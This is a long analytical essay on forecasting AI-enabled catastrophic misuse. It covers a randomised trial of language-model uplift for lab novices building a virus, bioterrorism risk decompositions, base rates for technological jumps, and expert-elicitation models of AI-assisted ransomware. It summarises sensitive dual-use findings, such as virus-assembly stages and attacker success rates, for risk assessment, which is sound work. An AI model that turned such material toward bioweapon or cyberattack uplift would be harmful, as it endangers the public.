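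The two panels had different mixes of people. Some members of the second may not have heard about o3's score, and others may have decided that such scores mean less than they had thought. Even so, a fivefold increase should have shown up at least partly in the second panel's forecasts. More likely, people who answer conditional questions exaggerate how much the condition would change their minds.

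Waiting until 2028 will hardly help to decide between 0.3% and 1.5%. The 77 respondents had a substitute question that could give an answer much sooner.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The forecasters had to predict the result of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, 81% of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet. One of them, with 77 people, could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

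The trial ran for eight weeks from late June 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, so participants had to find a method and choose their own materials. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these represent the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 who also had language models (5.2%). If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

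The results for single tasks looked somewhat better for the models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and producing the virus (18% against 12%), but slightly less often at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). None of these differences was statistically significant across everyone enrolled. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant (80% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). Leaving people out after random assignment can bias a comparison, but the two groups lost almost the same number, 13 and 12.

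Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It is therefore more likely that the models helped modestly than that they didn't help at all.

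### What the forecasters expected

The respondents were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They gave their forecasts before seeing any results. The last column shows the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them.

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
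| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. For the novices with language models, the superforecasters' forecast was 11 percentage points too high and the virologists' was 35 points too high. Parry and colleagues also ranked all the forecasters by accuracy on twelve questions about the trial. The top fifth had ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists.

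With so few forecasters, the differences between the groups are uncertain. Parry and colleagues used t-tests to compare virologists with everyone else and got p = 0.065 for the group with models and p = 0.179 for the internet-only group. When they compared superforecasters with all the experts, the values were 0.239 and 0.727. None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05. However, t-tests compare averages, so a few very high answers can hide a real difference between medians.

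They therefore also drew repeated random samples from their own forecasters and recalculated the medians each time. In more than 75% of these samples, the superforecasters had the lowest median, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Three groups can fall into six orders, so a particular order would come up about 17% of the time by chance. The order is probably real, but the evidence comes from one trial. A group whose members tend to give low numbers would have done well on most of that trial's questions, and the same tendency might make it do badly on the next.

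### Wrong about novices or wrong about AI

Parry and colleagues conclude that language models were less useful than the forecasters expected, but the trial is much stronger evidence that the forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed.

The forecasts of 27% and, from the superforecasters, 16% for the group with models were clearly too high. The chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million if the true rate were 27%, and about 1 in 280 if it were 16%. The whole panel's 12% forecast for the internet-only group is easier to defend, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

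The evidence about AI's effect comes from nine people who succeeded, four of whom had language models. If the models make no difference, nine successes are 2.4 times as likely to split this way as they would be if the models doubled the odds of success, and 4.7 times as likely as they would be if the models had the effect implied by the panel's 12% and 27%. These ratios only weakly favour a small effect. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

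The virologists predicted the effect of language models much better than they predicted the success rates. Their forecasts imply that language models make success 1.3 times as likely, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, whereas the superforecasters expected a doubling. In percentage points, the two groups expected nearly the same gain, ten for the virologists and eight for the superforecasters. Most of the virologists' error came from their forecast of a 30% success rate for novices without AI.

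### How the result changed estimates of outbreaks

Before the trial's result was known, the panel's median estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who most accurately forecast how novices would perform in the laboratory trial gave a median of 0.18%, only slightly lower than the panel's.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The answers moved closer together, but respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, so some of the agreement may come from following the group, as can happen in the Delphi method.

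The institute also asked what they would believe if a repeat in 2026 found a fivefold benefit, with 25% of novices succeeding with language models and 5% without. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If a share s of the risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same, then

1 + 4s = 0.7 / 0.3, so s ≈ 1/3

Answers to a second question imply nearly the same share. Respondents put the risk at 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded and at 0.3% if only 5% did, which gives s ≈ 0.37, as though about a third of the risk depended on how capable novices are. It is sensible to attribute only part of the risk to novices' ability, because the institute's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and trained people can also do harm. A novice who can complete the tasks would still need a motive, materials and a way to avoid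 getting caught.

These answers fit poorly with the respondents' first ones. Before the trial reported, the median respondent expected 27% of novices with language models to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When told to assume that 25% would succeed, the median respondent put the risk at 0.7%. The medians may come from different people, and the assumed internet-only rate was lower than respondents had expected, but an assumption so close to what they already believed should not have more than doubled their estimate. A question that singles out one condition makes that condition look important, and this may also have inflated the 1.5% for the virology test.

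### Too low on test scores and too high on practical help

Models matched a top team of virologists more than five years earlier than specialists in biology and biosecurity had expected. The specialists also overestimated how much such models would help novices. The trial's participants had access to o3, the model that had matched the virologists. According to an essay for METR (2026) by one of the trial's co-authors, o3 had also outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

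The two errors have opposite effects on an estimate of the risk. Models passed the test earlier than expected, which raises the estimate, but a pass indicated less help for novices than the experts had assumed, which lowers it. An estimate of 0.3% could remain unchanged because the two errors roughly cancelled out, but that is not a good reason to trust it.

Test scores may overstate how much language models help in practice because experts write the questions, using the right technical terms and including the details that matter. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices do not know what to ask and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models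 were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that the models would have helped, much as the forecasters had expected.

Poor use of the models could also explain part of the gap. Participants had four hours of training with them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although models can often give more information about a failed experiment from a photograph than from a beginner's description. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which counts against the idea that participants simply needed to use them more.

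The virologists' forecasts suggest another explanation, that experts overestimate what novices can do. Someone who has done a procedure hundreds of times may forget how many small decisions it involves. If the three tasks were independent, a 30% overall success rate would require a rate of about 67% on each. The actual rates with the internet alone were 55%, 18% and 12%. Active Site's planners also assumed rates far above these, after consulting experts and running pilot tests.

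The experts underestimated novices on one of the tasks, so overconfidence about novices cannot fully explain their errors. Researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people normally learn it beside someone who already knows how, but more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet. The experts seem to have trouble judging which steps will stop a beginner, and they learn little about that from years of successful work.

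The superforecasters may not have understood the laboratory work any better than the experts did. They gave lower forecasts than experts both for AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, which made them less accurate, and for this trial, which made them more accurate. Scepticism about dramatic results would produce both outcomes without any knowledge of biology. Such scepticism is often warranted for trials, and Hong and colleagues cite research in which forecasters on average overestimated the effects of social science treatments.

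### Bad advice or missing hands-on skill

Many people took the trial as evidence for a barrier of "tacit knowledge", practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. If a lack of this skill stopped the novices, better models might not help them much, but if the problem was bad advice from the models, the barrier could disappear with the next generation of models.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, they looked at a planning step that requires only a computer. In the trial's original data, 56 of the 60 people who reached this step appeared to have got it right. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 completed the task, a success rate of 41% for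 the hands-on part.

That 41% may be too optimistic for everyone else, because people who got a good plan from a 2025 model were probably more capable than average. Even so, the reanalysis attributes much of the failure to the models' advice rather than to participants' laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

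Better advice on this step alone would not have raised the overall success rate to the 27% the panel had predicted. Only 18% of the participants with models produced the virus, so no more than 18% could have completed all three tasks. To reach 27%, newer models would have to help with the other tasks as well.

A study of tasks done entirely on a computer supports the explanation based on the difficulty of hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biosecurity problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. The models were of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether the task requires an answer or a physical sample,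 though the two studies also differed in their tasks and in how they measured success.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection. The trial partly supports them, because many beginners learned to grow cells without a teacher or a chatbot. But very few people in either group completed all three tasks, and those who did had free materials, a working laboratory and no need to hide. Both sides of this argument can find support in the trial because it measured skills separately and didn't require anyone to combine them into a complete project.

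### What a trial of mid-2025 models leaves open

Before this trial there was almost no laboratory evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier trials, with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence that AI helped, and the other found a trend in its favour but was too small to be conclusive. The Active Site result deserves far more weight than either. It makes it unlikely that AI gave the average novice a very large benefit in mid-2025, and it provides a measurement of how often novices succeed without AI, which had previously been guessed.

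The trial's result has little bearing on experts, teams or people with some training, who may be better at recognising a good answer. It also describes the average participant, whereas an attack might need only one unusually able and determined person. An attacker could take longer than the eight weeks participants had, but would have to obtain the materials and equipment that participants received for free. The essay for METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

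The result also goes out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. The same essay proposes running large trials about twice a year. It argues that the shortage is of people who can organise them rather than of money, since this trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks cost. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still relied on a small trial in which novices wrote plans without entering a laboratory. The company said its own laboratory trials were at an early stage.

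After seeing the first trial's result, Parry's respondents predicted that 7% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their answers for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. They had overestimated the benefit the first time and now expected results close to the one they had been shown. But that result, 5.2% of 77 people, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%, so it does not justify such close agreement about a repeat. The respondents also answered before Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad advice explained many of the failures and that newer models had stopped giving it. That finding is a good reason to expect more than 7%, although the respondents' earlier overestimate is a reason not to expect a great deal more.

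## Historical analogies for bioterrorism and for sudden technical change

The panels that put the risk of a human-caused outbreak at 0.3% gave an overall judgment. A forecaster can also start from a reference class and divide the number of past events by the exposure, meaning the years, people or attempts in which they could have happened. The forecaster then adjusts the result for differences between the new case and the past ones.

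In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, estimated how many people would try to start an epidemic. One comparison was with attempts to assassinate US presidents, which Righetti put at about 32 in 400 million person-years, or 0.08 per million people a year. Righetti thought that attempts at epidemic terrorism were probably more than ten times rarer, but also that public records miss many plots. Righetti treated these adjustments as cancelling out, which gave a rate of about 0.1 per million people a year.

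The estimated rate depends as much on the number of person-years as on the count. Americans have lived about 19 billion person-years since 1945, so the 400 million figure must cover a much smaller group, probably Americans with science degrees. Dividing by the whole population's person-years would give a rate of about 0.002 per million, nearly fifty times lower.

### When the count is zero

If the event has never happened, dividing the count by the exposure gives a probability of zero, which is too confident. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened in k of the last n periods, his rule gives the chance that it happens in the next one as

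(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any data, every probability p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After k events in n periods, the weight on each p is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The rule's estimate is the mean of that distribution, (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 50% when there is no data.

No terrorist has yet started an epidemic, so k is 0. After n periods without an attack, the chance of at least one in the next m periods is m/(n + m + 1). These are the results for 2027:

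| Start of the count | Years without an attack | Chance in 2027, counting in years | Chance in 2027, counting in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 127 | 0.78% | 0.78% |
| 1970 | 57 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Release of ChatGPT, late 2022 | 4 | 16.7% | 19.7% |

The estimate varies more than twentyfold depending on the start date. Starting in 1900 uses the most data, but only the last four years include chatbots that can explain laboratory work. The unit of time can also matter a lot, but only when the record is short. Treating the four years since ChatGPT as a single period gives a 33% chance of an attack in the next four years, while counting the same years in months gives 49%.

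All of these figures are far above Righetti's baseline estimate of 0.15% a year for lone attackers. Laplace's rule would give 0.15% only after 665 years without an attack. The estimates are high because the rule initially treats a yearly probability between 50% and 60% as just as plausible as one below 10%, and a few decades without an attack are not enough to correct that. Another common starting assumption puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1 and changes the formula to (k + ½)/(n + 1). For the count from 1970, this halves the estimate to 0.86%. When no events have occurred, the forecast depends heavily on the starting assumption.

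A lack of past events is less of a problem for forecasting when there are many similar places to compare. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) describes estimates of terrorist events in some 12,000 cities from 1992 to 2010. For cities with few or no events in a given year, the researchers based their predictions on the previous year's data, and the predictions matched the actual numbers well. Forecasters can't make this kind of comparison for global epidemics, because there is only one world to observe.

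### Building the risk from its parts

Righetti's alternative was to split the event into steps, some of which have happened often enough to count. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, suggest that this may be particularly helpful for very rare events, since people find it hard to tell a probability of 0.00001 from one of 0.0000001. The GovAI model covers attacks by one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. It multiplies six quantities:

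Expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths per epidemic

Operational success covers everything outside the laboratory work itself, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. The first four quantities differ between groups of people. These are Righetti's middle values, with the yearly chance of a completed attack that they imply:

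| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance of an attack per year | 0.60% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

Righetti's tables differ slightly on a few of these inputs. The chances add up to 0.79% a year. Righetti put the probability that a released virus causes an epidemic at 20%, which brings the result to 0.16%. The report's simulations, which also allow for uncertainty in every input, give 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

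Three of the six inputs rest mainly on records. The numbers of people come from American education and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world population. For operational success, Righetti used a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded. Righetti also used less obvious comparisons, including 23 sophisticated heists, of which five failed. Righetti then raised the estimates, because someone who had already managed the laboratory work would be unusually capable. For deaths, the model uses natural epidemics since 1600 and assumes an average of about 2.5 million.

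The estimate of laboratory success relies mostly on judgment, but it uses historical data for how long attackers persist. From the planning times of past plots, Righetti estimated that about half drop out each time the required effort doubles, so that of those who put in a month, 32% would put in three months and 8% a year. The report checks this against how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. The chance of success after a given amount of effort comes largely from the same 68 experts and superforecasters who gave the 0.3% estimate for 2028, so the two estimates are not independent. The 20% estimate for escalation draws on private conversations with experts.

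### Two cases and a tenfold adjustment

Intent is the input that most needs historical evidence, but history helps least in estimating it. One database lists 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of them apparently with science degrees. Rose Hadshar, who built another database of cases for the project, concluded that about two science graduates might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. Two cases in 200 million person-years is a rate of 0.01 per million person-years. The comparison with presidential assassination attempts gives a rate of 0.1. Righetti's figure for science graduates, 0.03, is close to the geometric mean of the two.

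The figure for PhDs is ten times higher. Righetti argues that trained biologists are more aware of the option and more likely to try something they could succeed at, and mentions Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. This is plausible, but the adjustment is based on very little data and accounts for about two-thirds of the estimated risk. PhDs contribute about three-quarters of the baseline risk, and if they were no more willing than science graduates, the baseline would fall from 0.16% to 0.05%.

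Missing records could push the estimate the other way. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some experts told Righetti they thought more than ten people a year had such intentions.

### How the model represents AI

In Righetti's main AI scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. The estimated annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 12.75%.

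Only part of this increase follows from the trial result. With the middle values, raising the graduates' success rate from 1% to 11% and changing nothing else takes the risk from 0.16% to 0.47%, a threefold increase. The rest of the sevenfold increase comes from judgments about side effects for which there is no historical record. Righetti assumed that AI would also double the PhDs' success rate and raise other people's to 1%, which brings the risk to 0.69%. Righetti then doubled the willingness of everyone except the PhDs, since more people might try something that had become easier, which brings the risk to 1.14%.

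The trial with 153 novices found no such benefit from mid-2025 AI models. However, 6.6% of the participants with only the internet completed the core tasks, well above the risk model's 1% for science graduates. Replacing the 1% with 6.6% would double the baseline to 0.33%, but the figures aren't directly interchangeable because the trial was easier than a real attempt and did not involve influenza. Still, the example shows an advantage of splitting the problem into steps, which is that new evidence about one step can change the total without a new survey about epidemics.

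Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% without the AI capabilities and 0.6% with them, close to Righetti's. They had first read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, which may have brought their estimates closer to Righetti's. In several cases, two reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap.

The estimated death toll, which rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, probably understates the average. Multiplying 2.5 million deaths by 0.15% gives 3,750, and multiplying by 1.05% gives about 26,000. The published figures are probably medians of the simulations, which would be lower than the average because a few enormous epidemics contribute much of the expected harm.

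### How often technologies jump

The history of other technologies is the obvious reference class for sudden gains in AI capability. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large. They called a jump "robust" if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

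Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, 15 had a large one, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

The researchers treat the 32% as a loose upper bound on the chance that an arbitrary technology jumps, because they searched for trends that looked likely to contain jumps, using their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* instead used 50 technologies that its author considered a roughly random sample. Between 4 and 12 of them (8% to 24%) had a "big" discontinuity, depending on how strictly the author sorted them.

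Even within AI Impacts' data, the base rate depends on whether it is measured per year or per unit of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that large, robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year but accounted for 14% of all progress. A forecaster who uses the yearly rate would give a particular AI trend about a 1% chance of such a jump in the next decade. If AI makes as much progress in that decade as older technologies made in centuries, the share of progress is the better guide, and the chance could be many times higher.

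How far a technology was ahead of its time also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the trend was already accelerating.

Some of the jumps were also more predictable than they looked. Rockets had been getting faster and flying further for years before one could cross an ocean, and the first that could was far faster than any aeroplane. Grace points out that someone could have predicted the jump from rocket speeds, though not from the record speeds for crossing the Atlantic. An AI ability that is useless until it reaches some threshold could produce the same pattern, in which case forecasters would need to track it before it becomes useful.

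### Applying the jumps to AI

The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump of ten years or more in either. AI Impacts concluded elsewhere that the default chance of a large discontinuity on the way to artificial general intelligence is quite low. The group was not convinced by arguments that AI is an exception, but it did not rule them out.

That conclusion is only partly reassuring, because ten years of AI progress is an enormous amount. When METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months, ten years of progress meant about 17 doublings, or a 145,000-fold increase. A jump of that size would have taken models from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 70 working years. A jump worth one year of progress would not appear in AI Impacts' statistics, but it could leave a government with no time to prepare.

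Whether there was a jump can also depend on the metric. Epoch AI's index of general capability rose in a nearly straight line until mid-2026. But if the trend was one Millennium Prize Problem solved every 25 years, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about 25 years early, since it followed the Navier–Stokes proof by only eleven weeks. That would be a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, but hardly a robust one, because the trend consisted of a single earlier solution.

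Grace also noticed that sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to coincide with discontinuities. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, forecasters who see a discontinuity should expect faster progress afterwards instead of a return to the old trend. Many forecasters expected a return to the old trend after FrontierMath scores leapt at the end of 2024.

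### Experiments on structured analogies

In these examples the analyst chose the cases and decided how to use them. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tried to make analogy more disciplined. *Structured analogies in forecasting* (Green, 2004) describes a procedure in which experts list as many similar cases as they can, rate how similar each one is, and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. An administrator then turns their answers into a forecast, so the experts cannot override their own analogies.

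Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested this on eight conflicts in which participants had to predict the decisions people made:

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The unaided experts did little better than chance, and working together did not improve accuracy. The 60% figure is encouraging, but experts were not randomly assigned to that group. Those who had lived through a similar conflict may have forecast more accurately with any method.

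Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found that the experts' unaided forecasts were little better than the novices'. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28% of 68 high-confidence forecasts by experts were correct, compared with 41% of 35 low-confidence ones. A gap of that size would arise by chance nearly one time in five, so it does not show that confident forecasts are less accurate, but it gives no reason to trust confident experts more.

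These results support asking experts for specific precedents before asking for a forecast, but they give much weaker support for using analogy to forecast unprecedented events. Past conflicts ended in different ways, so analogies could point to different outcomes. If the question is whether a terrorist will start the first epidemic, every past case has the same outcome, so the procedure will produce a forecast of "no" however much the technology has changed.

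Goodwin and Wright identify this danger in their analysis of why forecasts of rare events fail. Structured analogies help people make the best use of a small reference class, but they can distract forecasters from events outside it. The class may be out of date, and it usually lacks the most extreme possible events because they are rare. Forecasters may choose the wrong statistical model, as when financial models that assumed normally distributed price changes made the 1987 stock market crash a 20-standard-deviation event. They may also mistake correlation for cause, or rely on examples that come easily to mind.

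The remaining problem is what Goodwin and Wright call "frame blindness", which means studying the wrong question out of habit or because of professional background. Splitting a problem into parts does not fix this, because the analyst chooses the parts. Righetti's model, for instance, leaves out states and larger terrorist groups, so it cannot estimate the total risk of AI-enabled biological attacks, as Righetti acknowledges. Goodwin and Wright conclude that every forecasting method they reviewed has fundamental weaknesses for rare events. They recommend protecting organisations against bad surprises and having people challenge the organisation's assumptions. Both measures would be useful even if nobody could estimate the probabilities well.

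### Who chooses the reference class

The main objection to analogy is that the choice of reference class determines the answer. Two people can agree on every historical fact and still disagree about which ones are relevant. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technologies themselves. If so, more historical cases may not bring people closer to agreement.

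Righetti's estimates of intent vary widely with the method used. If everyone's willingness changes in proportion, the rate of 0.01 per million from past biological cases gives a baseline risk of about 0.05% a year, and the rate of 0.1 per million from assassination attempts gives about 0.5%. Other methods in the report give a much wider range. Multiplying the number of people with certain extreme beliefs by how often such people act violently gives as little as 0.00002 per million, while the expert survey goes up to 100 per million for science graduates, which is five million times as high. Righetti had reasons to treat these as lower and upper bounds, such as signs that some survey respondents had misread the question, but still had to judge how much weight to give each method.

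Defenders of the method can reply that using several reference classes reveals this range, whereas a panel member who answers "0.3%" may have had one class in mind without saying so. A reader who thinks assassination attempts are a bad comparison can remove them and see what changes. This is a good reason to publish the comparisons, but the range covers only the classes that someone thought of.

Some conclusions hold across many reference classes. Multiplying everyone's willingness to attack by the same number changes the risk with and without AI by the same factor, so AI still increases the risk sevenfold. The model is therefore more useful for estimating how much AI could multiply the risk than for estimating the risk itself. But the multiplier also depends on who the likely attackers are. If PhDs are no more willing to attack than science graduates, AI raises the risk about nineteenfold,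 because novices, whom AI helps most, then account for more of the risk.

The Millennium Prize Problems provide one clear test of analogy on an AI question. The base rate counted from 2000 did about as well as the LEAP experts, while the one counted from when mathematicians posed the problems did much worse.

The bioterrorism estimates have had no comparable test, because a few years without an attack would be almost as likely at a yearly risk of 1.05% as at 0.15%. Trials can check the figures for laboratory success, and exercises in which testers try to order restricted DNA can check part of the figure for operational success. Intent is harder to measure from public data, but security agencies hold records of plots that never became public and could count how many of the plotters wanted an epidemic weapon. The people in these plots would be a better reference class than presidential assassins.

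## Expert estimates inside models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Righetti's bioterrorism model combined historical records with one analyst's judgment and the answers to an earlier survey. Cyberattacks suit this mixed approach better, because criminals attack companies every day and analysts have at least some figures from before AI could help the attackers. An analyst can split the harm into steps, use data where it exists, and ask experts only about the rest, mostly how much AI changes each step.

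Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. SaferAI, the organisation behind the work, wants regulators to be able to set limits on expected harm instead of on test scores. Each model multiplies four quantities:

Expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

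The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to get through every necessary stage.

### Ten groups of attackers, or between one and 40

One of the models covers ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attackers by starting from about 700 criminal affiliates. They assumed that roughly a third were organised teams of about ten people, that 40% of those targeted companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and locked data, and that 29% of those got in by the route in the scenario. This leaves about ten groups, after some rounding.

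Even this data-based part of the model contains a lot of judgment. The figure of 700 is built from assumptions about eight criminal networks. Published figures for how often attackers steal data as well as lock it ranged from 30% to 96%, partly because they measured different things. Using 90% instead of 40% would give 21 groups.

Murray and colleagues therefore gave ranges. They estimated 10 groups, with a 90% range from 1 to 40, and 200 attempts per group a year, with a range from 75 to 500. Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year. Multiplying the low ends gives 75, and multiplying the high ends gives 20,000, about 267 times as many.

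If the two quantities are independent, that overstates the uncertainty, since both are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. For independent quantities with roughly lognormal distributions, the widths combine on a logarithmic scale like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√((ln 40)² + (ln 6.67)²) = √(3.69² + 1.90²) ≈ 4.15

The 90% range for total attempts then spans a factor of about 63 (e^4.15). If the chance of success and the damage per attack are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the range for the yearly loss spans a factor of about 195 if all four errors are independent, and about 27,000 if they are perfectly correlated.

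An expert's errors on different questions are probably correlated, because someone who thinks AI is very useful to criminals will give high answers throughout. SaferAI's simulation allows for this by drawing a complete set of answers from one expert at a time. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes neither the number of attackers nor the number of attempts each makes, and another thinks it quadruples both. Averaging their answers to each question gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as many attacks. Keeping each expert's answers together multiplies attacks by either 1 or 16, for an average of 8.5.

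Small changes in the success rates of an attack's stages also compound. Five technical stages in the ransomware model have baseline success rates of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, which multiply to a combined rate of 11%. If AI raised each rate by a tenth of its value, the combined rate would rise to 18%.

### Private estimates, discussion and revision

SaferAI's panels used a version of the Delphi method called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general approach. In an earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked how likely a criminal group attacking a large company was to succeed at one step, building and deploying malicious software. Professional forecasters had put this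 chance at 25% without AI.

The two-hour session began with an introduction and a warm-up discussion. Experts then read about a task from Cybench, the set of hacking-competition problems, and privately estimated the group's chance of success if this was the hardest task its AI model could solve. After seven and a half minutes, they saw one another's answers and reasons and discussed them with a moderator for five minutes. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts didn't have to agree. They then had two and a half minutes to revise their answers, which the researchers pooled. The experts worked through five tasks this way, in order of how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them.

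The later ransomware study gave experts weeks instead of minutes and also asked for ranges. For each quantity, experts stated the lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and how confident they were that the true value lay within that range. Analysts fitted a probability distribution to those four numbers. Superforecasters ran the discussion between the two rounds.

The pilot split its experts into two groups, which received the same material. These are the ranges of their revised answers:

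| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The pooled estimate was 30% to 35% for the AI models of the time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve nearly every task in Cybench.

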